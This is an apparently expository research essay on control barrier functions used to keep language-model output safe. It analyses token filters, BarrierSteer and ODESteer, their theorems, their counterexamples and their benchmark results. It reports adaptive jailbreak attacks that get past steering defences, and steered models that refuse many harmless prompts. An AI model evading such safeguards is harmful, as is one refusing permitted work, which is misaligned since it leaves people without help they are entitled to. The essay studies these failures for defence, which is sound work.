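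The choice of state affects what h can depend on. If the state is the whole growing text, h can express a rule about the whole reply, but there are infinitely many states. With a window, the number of states is finite, and the windows form a Markov chain, a random process in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next. Both *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and Pakniyat use this description. Pakniyat also shows that under greedy decoding the text must eventually repeat in a loop, because a deterministic system with finitely many states has to revisit one of them. The drawback of a window is that h cannot depend on tokens outside it. If a reply spreads a dangerous recipe over 2,000 tokens and the window holds 1,024, no function of the window can recognise the whole recipe.

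### A barrier filter on the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue built a barrier filter on this model of generation in *CBF-LLM* (2024) and developed it further in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025). In both papers, the task is to keep text from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 positive in tone. The filter acts after the model computes its token probabilities and before a token is sampled, so it doesn't change the model's weights.

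For h they use an existing sentiment classifier, a RoBERTa language model that labels texts as negative, neutral or positive. It gives three scores that add up to one, and

h(x) = positive score − the larger of the other two.

A text with scores of 0.65 for positive, 0.25 for neutral and 0.10 for negative has h = 0.40. A neutral text has a negative h and counts as unsafe.

A candidate token v passes if

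h(x ⊕ v) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

which is the stepwise barrier condition with text as the state. Here γ is the share of the margin that one token may use up. (The 2025 paper writes γ for what is 1 − γ here. All values below follow the formula above.) From h = 0.40, the next text needs at least 0.28 if γ is 0.3, and at least 0.08 if γ is 0.8. At γ = 1 it only needs to be nonnegative, so the filter is an ordinary blocklist that rejects any token whose resulting text is unsafe.

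The filter sets the probability of every failing token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and the first one fails, the other two get 73% and 27%. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, of all distributions that use only passing tokens, this one is closest to the original as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the counterpart of the smallest correction in an ordinary safety filter. The divergence equals minus the natural logarithm of the total probability the model gave the passing tokens, about 1.1 here, so the filter changes little when the model already favoured those tokens.

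Random sampling is safe here because every token left in the draw has passed the test. Miyaoka and Inoue also mention a relaxed version that may fail with a small probability at each step, and those risks would accumulate over a long reply.

Running the classifier on every token in the vocabulary at each step would be slow, so the software starts with the most probable token and works down the list. It runs the classifier on the text with each token added and stops once 30 tokens have passed. It then samples the next token from those 30.

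### What the filter achieved

In the 2024 experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 samples of up to 30 new tokens from a single opening, which tells someone they will be a good researcher and breaks off at "but". All the filtered texts stayed positive, while some of the unfiltered ones turned negative. On average the filter rejected 210 candidates per text at γ = 1, 138 at γ = 0.8 and 162 at γ = 0.3. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that the barrier condition keeps the text positive with fewer interventions than a blocklist.

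The 2025 experiment is a better test. It used 50 five-token openings from Reddit. All of them started positive and turned non-positive when Llama 3 continued them without a filter. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated the results for naturalness and positiveness from 0 to 1.

| γ | Rejected candidates per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
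| 0 (h may never fall) | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |

The strictest setting gave by far the most positive text, but it rejected about 350 candidates for every token added, and one of its samples ends in a string of cheerful hashtags. The other settings show hardly any pattern. The blocklist beat three of the four intermediate values on naturalness and three on positiveness, and it rejected fewer candidates than two of them. The barrier condition has largely lost the advantage it had in 2024. The 2025 paper still recommends an intermediate value over the blocklist, but it treats the blocklist as the strictest setting, although the paper's own inequality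 makes it the mildest.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Freire and Nicotra showed that a γ below 1 adds nothing to the guarantee when the model of the system is perfect. The model is perfect here because the software can compute exactly what text results from appending a token. A smaller γ could still help by keeping the text away from the boundary. In the 2024 runs, the tokens chosen using the blocklist often left h close to zero.

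The filter kept h nonnegative, as the theorem guarantees, but a nonnegative h does not ensure that the text is positive. GPT-5-mini rated most of the filtered texts only moderately higher than the unfiltered ones, and one text that the blocklist passed in 2024 contains the words "your work is too tiny", addressed to the future researcher. This may be partly because RoBERTa was trained on complete texts but scores fragments here.

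The filter may also block acceptable text. For example, a compliment that begins "You are clumsy, but" looks negative until its second half arrives. For such cases, the 2025 paper adds a version that looks several tokens ahead. The software samples blocks of three tokens, keeps those that leave the text passing the filter, and picks one of them according to its probability. Miyaoka and Inoue compared this with an older method that takes the highest-scoring of K sampled blocks, even if the resulting text fails the filter. With two candidates, 30% of the older method's texts were non-positive and none of theirs were. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts, and theirs took less than half the time per token. However, the look-ahead version's guarantee holds only after every third token, and the texts in between may be unsafe.

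### Acceptable texts with no acceptable continuation

All of this assumes that at least one token passes. A classifier's score does not guarantee that, because a text can be acceptable while every continuation of it is bad.

A simple example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and for now no end-of-text token. A text is unacceptable if an a or a b comes directly after a b, or if any token comes after a c. The function h is 1 for acceptable texts and −1 for the others. Because h has only two values, every γ gives the same filter.

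When the text is "a", all three tokens pass the filter. If the software draws b, only c passes at the next step, which gives "abc". This text is acceptable and has the largest possible margin, but "abca", "abcb" and "abcc" all fail, so no token passes and the filter is stuck. If the model gives all passing tokens equal odds, the chance of drawing a ten times in a row is 1 in 59,049, so the filter almost always ends up stuck.

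The remedy is to work backwards from the dead ends:

1. Remove every acceptable text that has no acceptable continuation. These are the texts that end in c.
2. Check the rest again. A text that ends in b could only continue with c, and step 1 removed the result, so the texts that end in b go too.
3. Check once more. A text made up only of a's can continue with another a, so nothing else goes.

The remaining texts form a smaller safe set in which every text has a safe next token. If h is 1 on this set and −1 elsewhere, h is a control barrier function and the filter never gets stuck, but it writes only a's. Restricting the safe set in this way guarantees a safe continuation but may exclude most of the text people want.

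Dead ends also occur in real models. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) prompted GPT-2 for a number from 0 up to 1. They allowed a token only if it fitted the format ("0." followed by digits) and was among the model's 200 most probable tokens. If the first decimal was a digit from 1 to 5, the model could only end the text. After any other digit, no token met both conditions. Generation failed about 43% of the time.

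Their repair is the backward computation. They forbid each token that leads straight into a dead end and repeat this until nothing changes, since removing tokens can create new dead ends. This shifts the probabilities but loses no text that the model could have completed. In practice they do it during generation. When the software gets stuck, it deletes the last token, forbids it at that point, and continues. Over repeated runs the failure rate falls towards zero. This kind of backtracking is not available to a car, which cannot undo a collision, or to a chatbot once the user has read the token.

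#### Stopping as the safe move

Most language models can also end the text. If h scores only the words, the end token leaves the score unchanged, so it meets the barrier condition at every safe text and for every γ. If the software always permits the end token, any such classifier gives a genuine barrier function, though the reply may break off mid-sentence. Miyaoka and Inoue consider stopping a text once it turns undesirable and reject this as too strong an intervention.

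However, the end token has to be available. In the GPT-2 example, the format allowed the text to end after "0.7", but the end token was not among the 200 most probable tokens. Miyaoka and Inoue's procedure has a similar weakness, because it searches until 30 tokens pass the filter and does not specify what happens if fewer than 30 in the vocabulary pass, even if the end token is one of them. A filter that relies on stopping should exempt the end token from such limits.

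Stopping also doesn't help if the rule requires more than harmless words. Half a program doesn't run, and a reply that gives the dose of a medicine but stops before the warning may be worse than either a full answer or no answer. Rules like these require finding the smaller set.

### Too many texts to check

The backward computation would finish for any model with a finite window, but only in principle. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which makes

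50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4814

full windows. Shorter texts add almost nothing to this. Even the 30-token continuations of a single prompt number about 10^141 with this vocabulary.

Most of these texts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that the effective number of states is much smaller, because only a few words can sensibly follow any given context. Even if we allow only ten words at each place, 10^1024 windows remain. A barrier theorem also has to cover the gibberish if a user can type it.

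Barrier theory does not need smoothness here, but the lack of it makes testing harder. In a smooth system, engineers can check a grid of states and bound what happens between them. They cannot do this with texts. Bhargava and colleagues found that adding four or fewer prompt tokens can turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one, so testing one text provides little evidence about another that differs by a few words.

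Soatto and colleagues instead propose running the model ahead from the current text, estimating the probability that the text becomes toxic, and acting while that probability is still low. They point out that a classifier that steps in only at the boundary may act "too little too late", and that meaning, as they define it, belongs to complete sentences anyway. The estimate takes future text into account, but it comes from samples and so guarantees nothing about unsampled continuations.

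One example is enough to show that a safe continuation exists. Suppose the software keeps in reserve one complete continuation that passes the classifier at every token and then ends. It accepts a newly drawn token only if it can find another such continuation from there, and otherwise it follows the one in reserve. It therefore never reaches a point with no safe continuation, and it doesn't have to enumerate every possible continuation. However, it needs the first continuation before the reply begins, and the method takes a lot of compute. For a 500-token reply, simulating just one new continuation at every step means generating about 125,000 tokens.

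### What the text does not contain

Pakniyat objects that descriptions like that of Bhargava and colleagues reduce the whole network to a static operator from text to probabilities, leaving the layers in between out of the state. Such a description is enough for a filter that only vetoes tokens. But the internal vectors may indicate where a reply is heading before the words do, and an h that depends only on text cannot use them.

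The problem is harder if the software also edits the model's activations, its internal vectors, during generation, as Tran and colleagues do. The edits affect the keys and values in the cache, and through them the later tokens. Two runs can then have the same text but different probabilities for the next token, because one received a stronger edit 50 tokens ago. The text therefore no longer meets the definition of a state, unless a fixed rule derives every edit from the text itself.

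The token veto still works under these edits, because it tests the resulting text and does not depend on where the probabilities came from. A simulated estimate of risk is valid only if the simulation reproduces the edits too. A barrier theorem about the edits themselves cannot use the text as its state, because an edit changes h only through the tokens that the software later draws. The theorem's condition needs a state inside the model that the edit acts on directly.

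## Tokens as time: one layer's hidden vector as the state

In BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues define the state as a single vector, the residual stream at layer 20 for the newest token, and still measure time in tokens. This vector is about the smallest state inside the model that an edit could act on. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the four open models they test, it has 1,536 components however long the text gets.

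The hidden vector has a fixed size, so the barrier function has a fixed domain, which it would not have if the state were the growing text. Control is also about as strong as it could be, because the software can overwrite the vector before it reaches layer 21. The overwrite changes only the newest position, so the key-value cache stays valid. The main weakness is that one vector does not determine the next, because attention also draws on the cache.

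### Learning the safe set from replies

Nobody can write down which vectors are safe, so Tran and colleagues learn the safe set from examples. They use HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests and attacks that try to make a model comply with them. They train on 320 of its 400 requests and keep 80 for testing. They attack the model with nine methods, and a separate classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe. Every vector in a reply gets the label of the whole reply. For Gemma-2-9B, this gives about 2.1 million safe vectors and 670,000 unsafe ones.

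If a harmful reply opens with "Sure", the vector for "Sure" counts as unsafe. Tran and colleagues justify this by noting that the vector already reflects the prompt and all the text so far. The resulting score is closer to a prediction of how the reply will turn out than to an assessment of the words so far.

Four neural networks each turn the vector x into a number, and x counts as safe if all four numbers, h₁(x) to h₄(x), are zero or positive. (The paper writes h for the vector and b for the networks.) In training, a vector labeled safe is penalized for each negative number, and a vector labeled unsafe is penalized unless at least one number is below a small negative margin.

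The networks are trained as classifiers, and this training does not account for how x moves from one token to the next, so they are only candidates for barrier functions. That is less of a concern than usual because the control is so strong that, for a single network, some correction meets the barrier condition wherever the gradient is not zero.

### The correction at each token

The continuous-time theorem needs a velocity. Tran and colleagues take one token as the unit of time and use the difference between successive vectors,

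v = x(t) − x(t−1).

They model the motion as dx/dt = u, with no term for what the transformer does by itself. The transformer enters only through v, which they treat as the proposed control that a safety filter may correct. In the May 2026 version of the method, each token goes through four steps:

1. The model computes x(t), the layer-20 vector for the newest token.
2. If every h_k(x(t)) is zero or positive, the software leaves x(t) alone.
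3. Otherwise it finds the u closest to v that satisfies ∇h_k(x(t))·u ≥ −αh_k(x(t)) for every k.
4. It replaces x(t) with x(t−1) + u, runs the remaining layers and picks the next token.

∇h_k is the gradient of h_k, so the left-hand side in step 3 is the rate at which h_k would change if x moved at velocity u. Step 3 is the usual quadratic program of a safety filter, so if v already satisfies the condition, u = v and the filter leaves x(t) unmodified.

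BarrierSteer is faster than SaP, an older method that keeps the same kind of vector inside a region with flat sides. SaP runs 100 steps of gradient descent for each correction. On one set of test requests, Qwen2-1.5B took 35 seconds without steering, 39 seconds with BarrierSteer and 102 seconds with SaP.

### Merging several barriers

The quadratic program slows down as the number of networks grows, and with 60 of them it takes about 275 milliseconds per token. By default, BarrierSteer therefore merges the networks into one function,

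H(x) = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κh_k(x)),

which takes about 9 milliseconds. H is a smooth substitute for the smallest of the h_k and is never larger than it, so H ≥ 0 implies that every h_k is zero or positive. The constant κ determines how close H comes to the smallest value. If two networks give 0.2 and 0.5, H is 0.195 at κ = 10. At κ = 1 it is −0.354, although both constraints hold.

Tran and colleagues tested merging on Qwen2-1.5B with 14 networks, one for each category of harm in another dataset, WildGuardMix. Without steering, 22.8% of replies were harmful. The exact quadratic program reduced this to 1.8%, and the merged function reduced it to 7.6% at κ = 50 and 0.9% at κ = 0.01. Oddly, the very crude approximation at κ = 0.01 did better than both the close one at κ = 50 and the exact program. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a small κ taking more of the constraints into account.

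A simpler explanation for the low rate of harm is that the corrections may just be very large. If K networks all give the value m, then H = m − (ln K)/κ. With 14 networks and κ = 0.01, the formula subtracts 264. Unless the networks' values run into the hundreds, H is then far below zero, and the correction is as large as it would be for an enormous violation. Results on Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation. With four networks, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 71% to 44%.

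### What the theorem promises

Tran and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 23 February 2026 and have since narrowed its claim. In that version's Theorem 1, a vector that starts in the safe set stays there for all time, which they equate with "safety guarantees for LLM". One that starts outside approaches the set exponentially. The February abstract describes the method as "enforcing safety", and the abstract of *BarrierSteer* in the ICLR listing has "enforcing safety guarantees".

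By May, the abstract of *BarrierSteer* was worded more carefully. The version listed by ICML, a later conference, describes steering "with respect to learned safety constraints" and makes the guarantees "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property".

The theorem became narrower too. The May proof treats one edit at a time and assumes that during the edit the vector moves exactly as dx/dt = u, with dH/dt ≥ −αH throughout. After one unit of time,

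H(new) ≥ e^(−α)H(old).

A positive H therefore stays positive, and a negative H moves towards zero. This ordinary barrier argument is correct for the motion it describes, but the software moves the vector differently. It checks the inequality at one point and then takes a whole step, and it computes the gradient at the new vector but starts the step from the old one.

The theorem's guarantee about staying in the safe set has little practical use, because the software edits a vector only if one of its scores is negative, which means the vector is already outside the set. For such a vector, the theorem guarantees an approach to the safe set at an exponential rate, but the vector may never reach it.

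Tran and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and they say BarrierSteer provides no worst-case guarantee. The training data are finite, while the range of possible replies and vectors is enormous, so a learned barrier cannot certify all of them. A vector can also look safe at layer 20 while the later layers and the choice of tokens still produce harmful text.

### A step that passes the check and ends outside the safe set

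A one-dimensional example shows the gap between a continuous motion and a whole token step. Let x be a number with one barrier function, h(x) = x² − 1, and let α = 0.01. The safe set has two pieces, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. The previous value of x was −1.2, where h = 0.44. The model now produces x = 0.9, where h = −0.19.

Because h is negative, the software runs the quadratic program. The proposed velocity is 0.9 − (−1.2) = 2.1, and the slope of h at 0.9 is 1.8, so h seems to be rising at a rate of 3.78. The condition requires a rate of only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019. The program therefore returns the proposed velocity unchanged, and x stays at 0.9, outside the safe set.

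A continuous path from −1.2 to 0.9 would cross the boundary at −1, where a controller acting continuously would have stopped it. The software checks only the end of the step, where x is moving toward the other safe piece and h is rising.

The discrete-time condition would reject this step. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), which applies a learned barrier to the internal vectors of a robot's planner, writes the condition with αΔt in place of γ, where Δt is the length of a step. If a step is one token, Δt = 1 and γ = α. The next h must then be at least 0.99 × 0.44 ≈ 0.436, but here it is −0.19. The nearest acceptable x is about 1.2, in the other safe piece. The condition permits a jump across the gap because only the end point has to satisfy it.

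The February version of the software computed the gradient at the previous vector, which would have caught this case but misses others. For example, if h(x) = 1 − x² and the previous value is 0, the slope there is zero, so every velocity passes, including one that takes x to 2, where h = −3.

Control engineers face this problem when a controller acts only at intervals. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, state that meeting the continuous condition only at the sampling instants is "not sufficient for safety". They tighten the condition by a margin that covers how much dh/dt could worsen before the next sample. One version of the margin is half the length of the interval times a bound on the second derivative of h. Using it here would require a bound on the curvature of a five-layer network along any step the vector might take. The steps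 may be large, because each token starts from its own embedding and nothing in the architecture keeps successive vectors close together.

Breeden and colleagues need the margin because a spacecraft or a car keeps moving between samples. A layer-20 vector has no values between tokens, so the software can evaluate h at the edited vector and correct it again if the result is negative. This takes one more run of some small networks. If the corrections succeeded at every token, the edited vectors would always be in the learned safe set, and no theorem about velocities would be needed. Tran and colleagues apply one correction per token and acknowledge that the edited vector may be outside the set afterwards.

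### Results on fixed and adaptive attacks

On HarmBench's fixed attacks, whose prompts do not change in response to the defence, BarrierSteer reduced attack success from 19.5% to 0% on Gemma-2-9B and from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B. With SaP, the rates were 8% and 23.9%, respectively.

Adaptive attacks search for prompts that work while the steering is on. Steering lowered their success rate from 70% to 53% on Gemma and from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral. Tran and colleagues warn that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks does not show absolute robustness.

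Even the drop on Gemma is doubtful. The 53% has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs, and the other six values of α that Tran and colleagues tried gave between 64% and 73%. The paper gives α = 0.01 as the setting for its main results, but its numbers for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2-7B match its runs at α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence.

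The effect on Ministral is much clearer, and so is the downside. The table gives results for five values of α. The second column is (ln 2)/α, the number of tokens the theorem's local model would need to halve a violation. Refusals are the share of 250 harmless prompts, from a test called XSTest, that the model declined to answer.

| α | Tokens to halve a violation | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
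| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 693 | 18.2% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 8.6% | 61.3% | 15.5% | 64.5% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.8% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.3% | 11.3% | 68.3% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.0% | 7.3% | 57.9% | 43.9% |

Ministral scores 64.7% on MMLU without steering, so α = 0.1 lowers its score only slightly. At α = 0.2 it refuses two thirds of the harmless prompts, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems drops from 62.6% to 10.3%. At that setting, the model is hard to misuse partly because it also fails at legitimate tasks. Qwen2-1.5B similarly refuses 77% of harmless prompts at α = 1, and its MMLU score falls from 55.7% to 37.8%. Gemma's score falls less, from 71.9% unsteered to 65.3% at α = 1, and its refusals hardly change with α.

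### How much of the effect the theorem explains

The theorem's rate of convergence does not seem to explain why the edits reduce attack success, since convergence is very slow when α is small. At α = 0.01, an edit removes about 1% of the violation under the local model, so halving the violation takes 69 tokens. At α = 0.001, halving it takes 693 tokens, which is longer than many replies. Yet at α = 0.001, the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 19.5% to 3.1% on Gemma and from 23.9% to 0.2% on Qwen2-1.5B.

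The explanation probably lies in the way the software takes its step. Suppose there is a single barrier function and it is linear, so that the safe set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the program has to correct the velocity, the algebra gives

h(edited) = h(previous) + α|h(new)|.

For example, suppose the previous vector scored 0.3, the new one scores −0.7, and α = 0.01. The edited vector scores 0.307, while the local model in the theorem guarantees only an improvement from −0.7 to about −0.693. Of the total correction of 1.007, 1 cancels the fall since the last token and 0.007 comes from α. A linear barrier would give a real one-step guarantee, since an edited vector is safe whenever the previous one was, for any positive α.

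The same formula achieves much less if the previous vector was already unsafe. If the previous vector is at −0.5 and the new one is at −0.7, the edit raises the new one only to −0.493, which is still unsafe. This matters for attacks because a malicious prompt may put the first vector outside the safe set. The attack success rates don't measure how many edited vectors ended up inside the safe set.

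Tran and colleagues tried linear barriers in the test with 14 categories of harm. With the merged function, the rate of harmful replies was 2.9% for linear barriers and 0.9% for neural networks. With the exact program, the rates were 8.9% and 1.8%. The curved networks separate harmful from harmless vectors better, but their curvature allows a step to pass the check and still end outside the set.

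The equation dx/dt = u also implies that the next vector continues from the edited one, which is not true in a transformer. The next token's layer-20 vector depends on that token's embedding and on the vectors of earlier tokens below layer 20. An edit at layer 20 affects only the layers above it, so it can change the next layer-20 vector only by changing which token the model chooses. If the token stays the same, the next layer-20 vector is the same as it would have been without the edit. Any gradual progress towards the safe set is therefore in the software's memory, because the software measures the next velocity from the edited vector it has stored.

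The more standard approach would be to learn a model that predicts the next vector and build the barrier on that model. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) works out how errors in such a model weaken the guarantee. If a prediction is off by at most e, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the guarantee holds only for the larger set where h ≥ −Le/α. At α = 0.01, the threshold drops from 0 to −100Le. A small α makes the steering gentle, but it would also make the guarantee very sensitive to errors in the model.

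On Gemma, Tran and colleagues also tried using their networks only to detect unsafe vectors and applying a fixed edit to each one. Fixed attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the edit added a fixed vector and 12.5% when it removed a fixed direction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. Following the gradient of a learned score is thus much better than pushing every vector the same way. But a method can follow such a gradient without a barrier condition on successive tokens. *ODESteer*, for example, integrates an equation within a single edit. Isolating the effect of the barrier condition would require comparing BarrierSteer with a step of the same length up the same gradient, taken without reference to the previous token.

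## Steering strength as time

Any method that edits a model's activations has to decide how far to push them. In *ODESteer*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the amount of pushing as the clock. The model runs up to one chosen layer, where the software takes the residual-stream vector a of the newest token and moves it along

da/dt = v(a)

from t = 0 to t = T. The remaining layers then run on a(T). No layer runs and no token appears while t advances, so this steering time is separate from both the depth clock and the token clock. It starts again at zero for every edit.

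### Activation addition as one Euler step

The usual way to steer a model is activation addition, which replaces a with

a + T·v(a).

Activation steering adds T·v(a) to an activation a, where v(a) is a direction that researchers find by comparing activations from good and bad examples, and T sets the strength. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is Euler's method with a single step of length T. The software can therefore split this addition into smaller steps and recompute the direction after each one.

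Splitting the push into smaller steps can change where the activation ends up. Suppose the safe set is a disc of radius 1, with h(x, y) = 1 − x² − y², and v is the unit vector pointing up the slope of h, towards the centre. An activation starts at (3, 0) and T is 4.5. A single step of 4.5 overshoots the disc and lands at (−1.5, 0), where h is −1.25. Ten steps of 0.45 end at (0.3, 0), where h is 0.91.

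### The barrier function and the edit

ODESteer compares two probability densities, p₊ for activations from desired examples and p₋ for activations from undesired ones. The barrier function is

h(a) = ln(p₊(a) / p₋(a)).

At h = 0 the activation is equally typical of both groups, and at h = 3 it is about 20 times as typical of the desired one. An activation just inside the safe set is therefore a borderline case. The direction v is the gradient of h scaled to length one, so t is the distance the activation has travelled.

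Two older methods fit this scheme. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is the gradient of h if both groups are Gaussian with identity covariance. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) fits a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and uses its weights as the direction. In both cases h is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere, so ten small steps end at the same point as one step of the same total length. Solving the differential equation in small steps changes the result only if h is nonlinear.

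To get a curved h, Zhao and colleagues scale each activation to length one, compute 8,000 random features that approximate a polynomial of degree 2, and fit a logistic regression on these features. They train it on the last token of each example but apply the edit at every new token, so h also has to work on tokens in the middle of a reply. The software takes ten Euler steps of length T/10, with T between 4 and 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 20 and 23 for Falcon-7B. On Llama, they edit layer 14 of 32, and generation slows by about 7%.

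### Results

Zhao and colleagues compared ODESteer with eight other steering methods on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All methods edited the same layer, which they chose by finding where CAA worked best. There were three tasks:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. The score is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, as two language models judge them.
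- UltraFeedback tests helpfulness. The score is how often a reward model prefers the steered reply to the unsteered one, over 500 prompts.
- RealToxicityPrompts supplied 500 toxic openings for the model to continue. An automatic rater scores the continuations from 0 to 1.

The paper reports improvements of 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. These figures match ODESteer's average lead, in percentage points, over the best competing method on each model. The improvement over no steering is larger. On Llama, ODESteer raised the TruthfulQA score from 45.0% to 63.2% and reduced toxicity from 0.226 to 0.116.

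An ablation on three of the models separates the effect of a curved h from the effect of following the differential equation. These are the TruthfulQA scores, with ITI as the linear method:

| Model | No steering | Linear h, one step | Curved h, one step | Curved h, ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 29.0% | 34.7% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 46.4% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
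| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 54.4% | 62.1% | 63.2% |

On average, the curved h adds 8.5 points and the extra steps add 1.4. A single step with the curved h beats all eight competing methods on these models, and replacing Euler's method with a more accurate solver adds at most 0.6 points. The extra steps add about 2 points on UltraFeedback, but repeated runs vary by about that much. These results are good evidence that a curved h helps, but only weak evidence that following the path accurately does.

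ODESteer's lead over other methods also looks less secure after a later test. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues reran it on the same three tasks in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026). On TruthfulQA, it beat CAA by 1.5 to 2 points on three models and lost to it by 5.8 points on Falcon. In the original paper, it had beaten CAA on all four models, by 14 points on Mistral. Most of the change on Mistral comes from CAA, which scored 45.9% in the original and 63.2% in the rerun. My best guess is that steering strength explains the difference, since Zhao and colleagues describe tuning T for ITI and one other baseline but give CAA's formula without a multiplier.

 

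### Why a continuous-time theorem fits here

A continuous-time theorem is most likely to apply when steering strength is treated as time. ODESteer defines the differential equation directly, and because v depends only on the current vector a, that vector determines the rest of the path. The vector has a fixed size, the software can move it in any direction, and no token is drawn and no user intervenes during the motion. The only approximation is the Euler step, which the software can shrink without running the model again. In the other readings, the match is weaker. When depth is time, the differential equation only approximates what the layers do, and BarrierSteer assumes a motion between tokens that the transformer does not follow.

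If h never falls along the path, an activation that starts in the safe set stays there. The *ODESteer* project page makes only this claim, which is correct.

But the guarantee covers the path of one edit at one layer, and the layers above receive only its end point, a(T). If the path left the safe set at t = 1 and came back at t = 2, the text would be unaffected. As with BarrierSteer, the software could evaluate h at the edited vector without needing a theorem. ODESteer doesn't make this check, and it pushes every activation the same distance T, even those that were already safe.

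### A rising h may never reach zero

Steering is mostly for activations that start outside the safe set, so reaching the set matters more than staying in it. In Proposition 1, Zhao and colleagues simplify the theorem in Ames and colleagues into the false claim that if dh/dt > 0 everywhere, every path will eventually enter the safe set and remain there.

Take a state with two components, x and y, that moves according to

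dx/dt = e^(−y), dy/dt = 1,

and let h = x, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0. Then dh/dt = e^(−y), which is positive everywhere. From (−5, 0), y equals t and x equals −4 − e^(−t). So x keeps rising, but it never gets past −4.

ODESteer instead sets v to the gradient direction, which in this example would reach the safe set at t = 5. With that choice, dh/dt equals the length of the gradient, and the paper's Proposition 2 shows only that this is positive almost everywhere. A path can stop at a point where the gradient is zero. If h = y² − x² − 1, an activation at (2, 0) moves straight to the origin, where the gradient is zero and h is −1. Few starting points lead exactly there, but paths that pass nearby take longer to reach the safe set and may not get there before the edit stops at T. Zhao and colleagues plotted h along the paths of 100 undesired activations from TruthfulQA and found that it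 rose consistently, which supports the method on that task.

The original theorem requires dh/dt ≥ −αh outside the safe set too, so h must rise there at a rate of at least α|h|. The counterexample doesn't meet this condition, because with α = 1 the rate near x = −4 would have to be about 4. Under this stronger condition, the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the state approaches the safe set if the set is bounded or if solutions exist for all time. If the set is unbounded, the existence of solutions for all time is not enough. Let h = x·e^(−y), with x constant and dy/dt = 1. From (−5, 0), h rises towards zero exactly as the condition requires with α = 1, yet the state stays 5 units from the safe set. This problem does not arise when h is linear. The safe set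 is then a half-space, which is also unbounded, but outside it |h| is proportional to the distance from the safe set.

Even a state that approaches the set may never enter it. *Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives a condition that guarantees entry. Outside the set it requires

dh/dt ≥ γ|h|^ρ, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

The state then arrives no later than t = |h(0)|^(1−ρ) / (γ(1−ρ)). When ρ = 0, h rises at a rate of at least γ. For ODESteer, it would be enough to show that the gradient's length stays above some γ until the path enters the set, and to choose T ≥ |h(0)|/γ. A linear h meets the gradient condition automatically, but a curved h has to be checked.

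### Later layers and later tokens

A higher h does not always mean better text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed how the next token's probabilities change as activation addition gets stronger. In their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens that express the target concept peak later than the others, which leaves a useful range of strengths, but very strong steering concentrates the probability on a few tokens. They found the same pattern in experiments on real language models. A linear h, by contrast, rises for as long as the push continues. Zhao and colleagues also found that too large a T damages the output.

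The estimate of h is also less reliable far from the examples that produced it. Dalili and colleagues fitted several steering methods on TruthfulQA and found that some substantially reduced accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge. They added a gate that weakens the edit when a prompt looks unlike the training examples. With such a gate on Llama, ODESteer and three other methods kept nearly all of the model's normal accuracy on those tests but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on TruthfulQA.

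Each new token starts the process over, as it does on the depth clock, and later tokens can counteract the edit. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that they sometimes recovered mid-reply while the steering was still on, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right". Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly at a rate of 3.8%. The same resistance could weaken an edit meant to make a model safer.

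### Diffusion samplers

Diffusion models also use an artificial time, but theirs is the time of the generation process itself. They start from random noise and remove a little at each step until an image or a planned path for a robot remains. The model computes each step from the current state, and the last state is the output.

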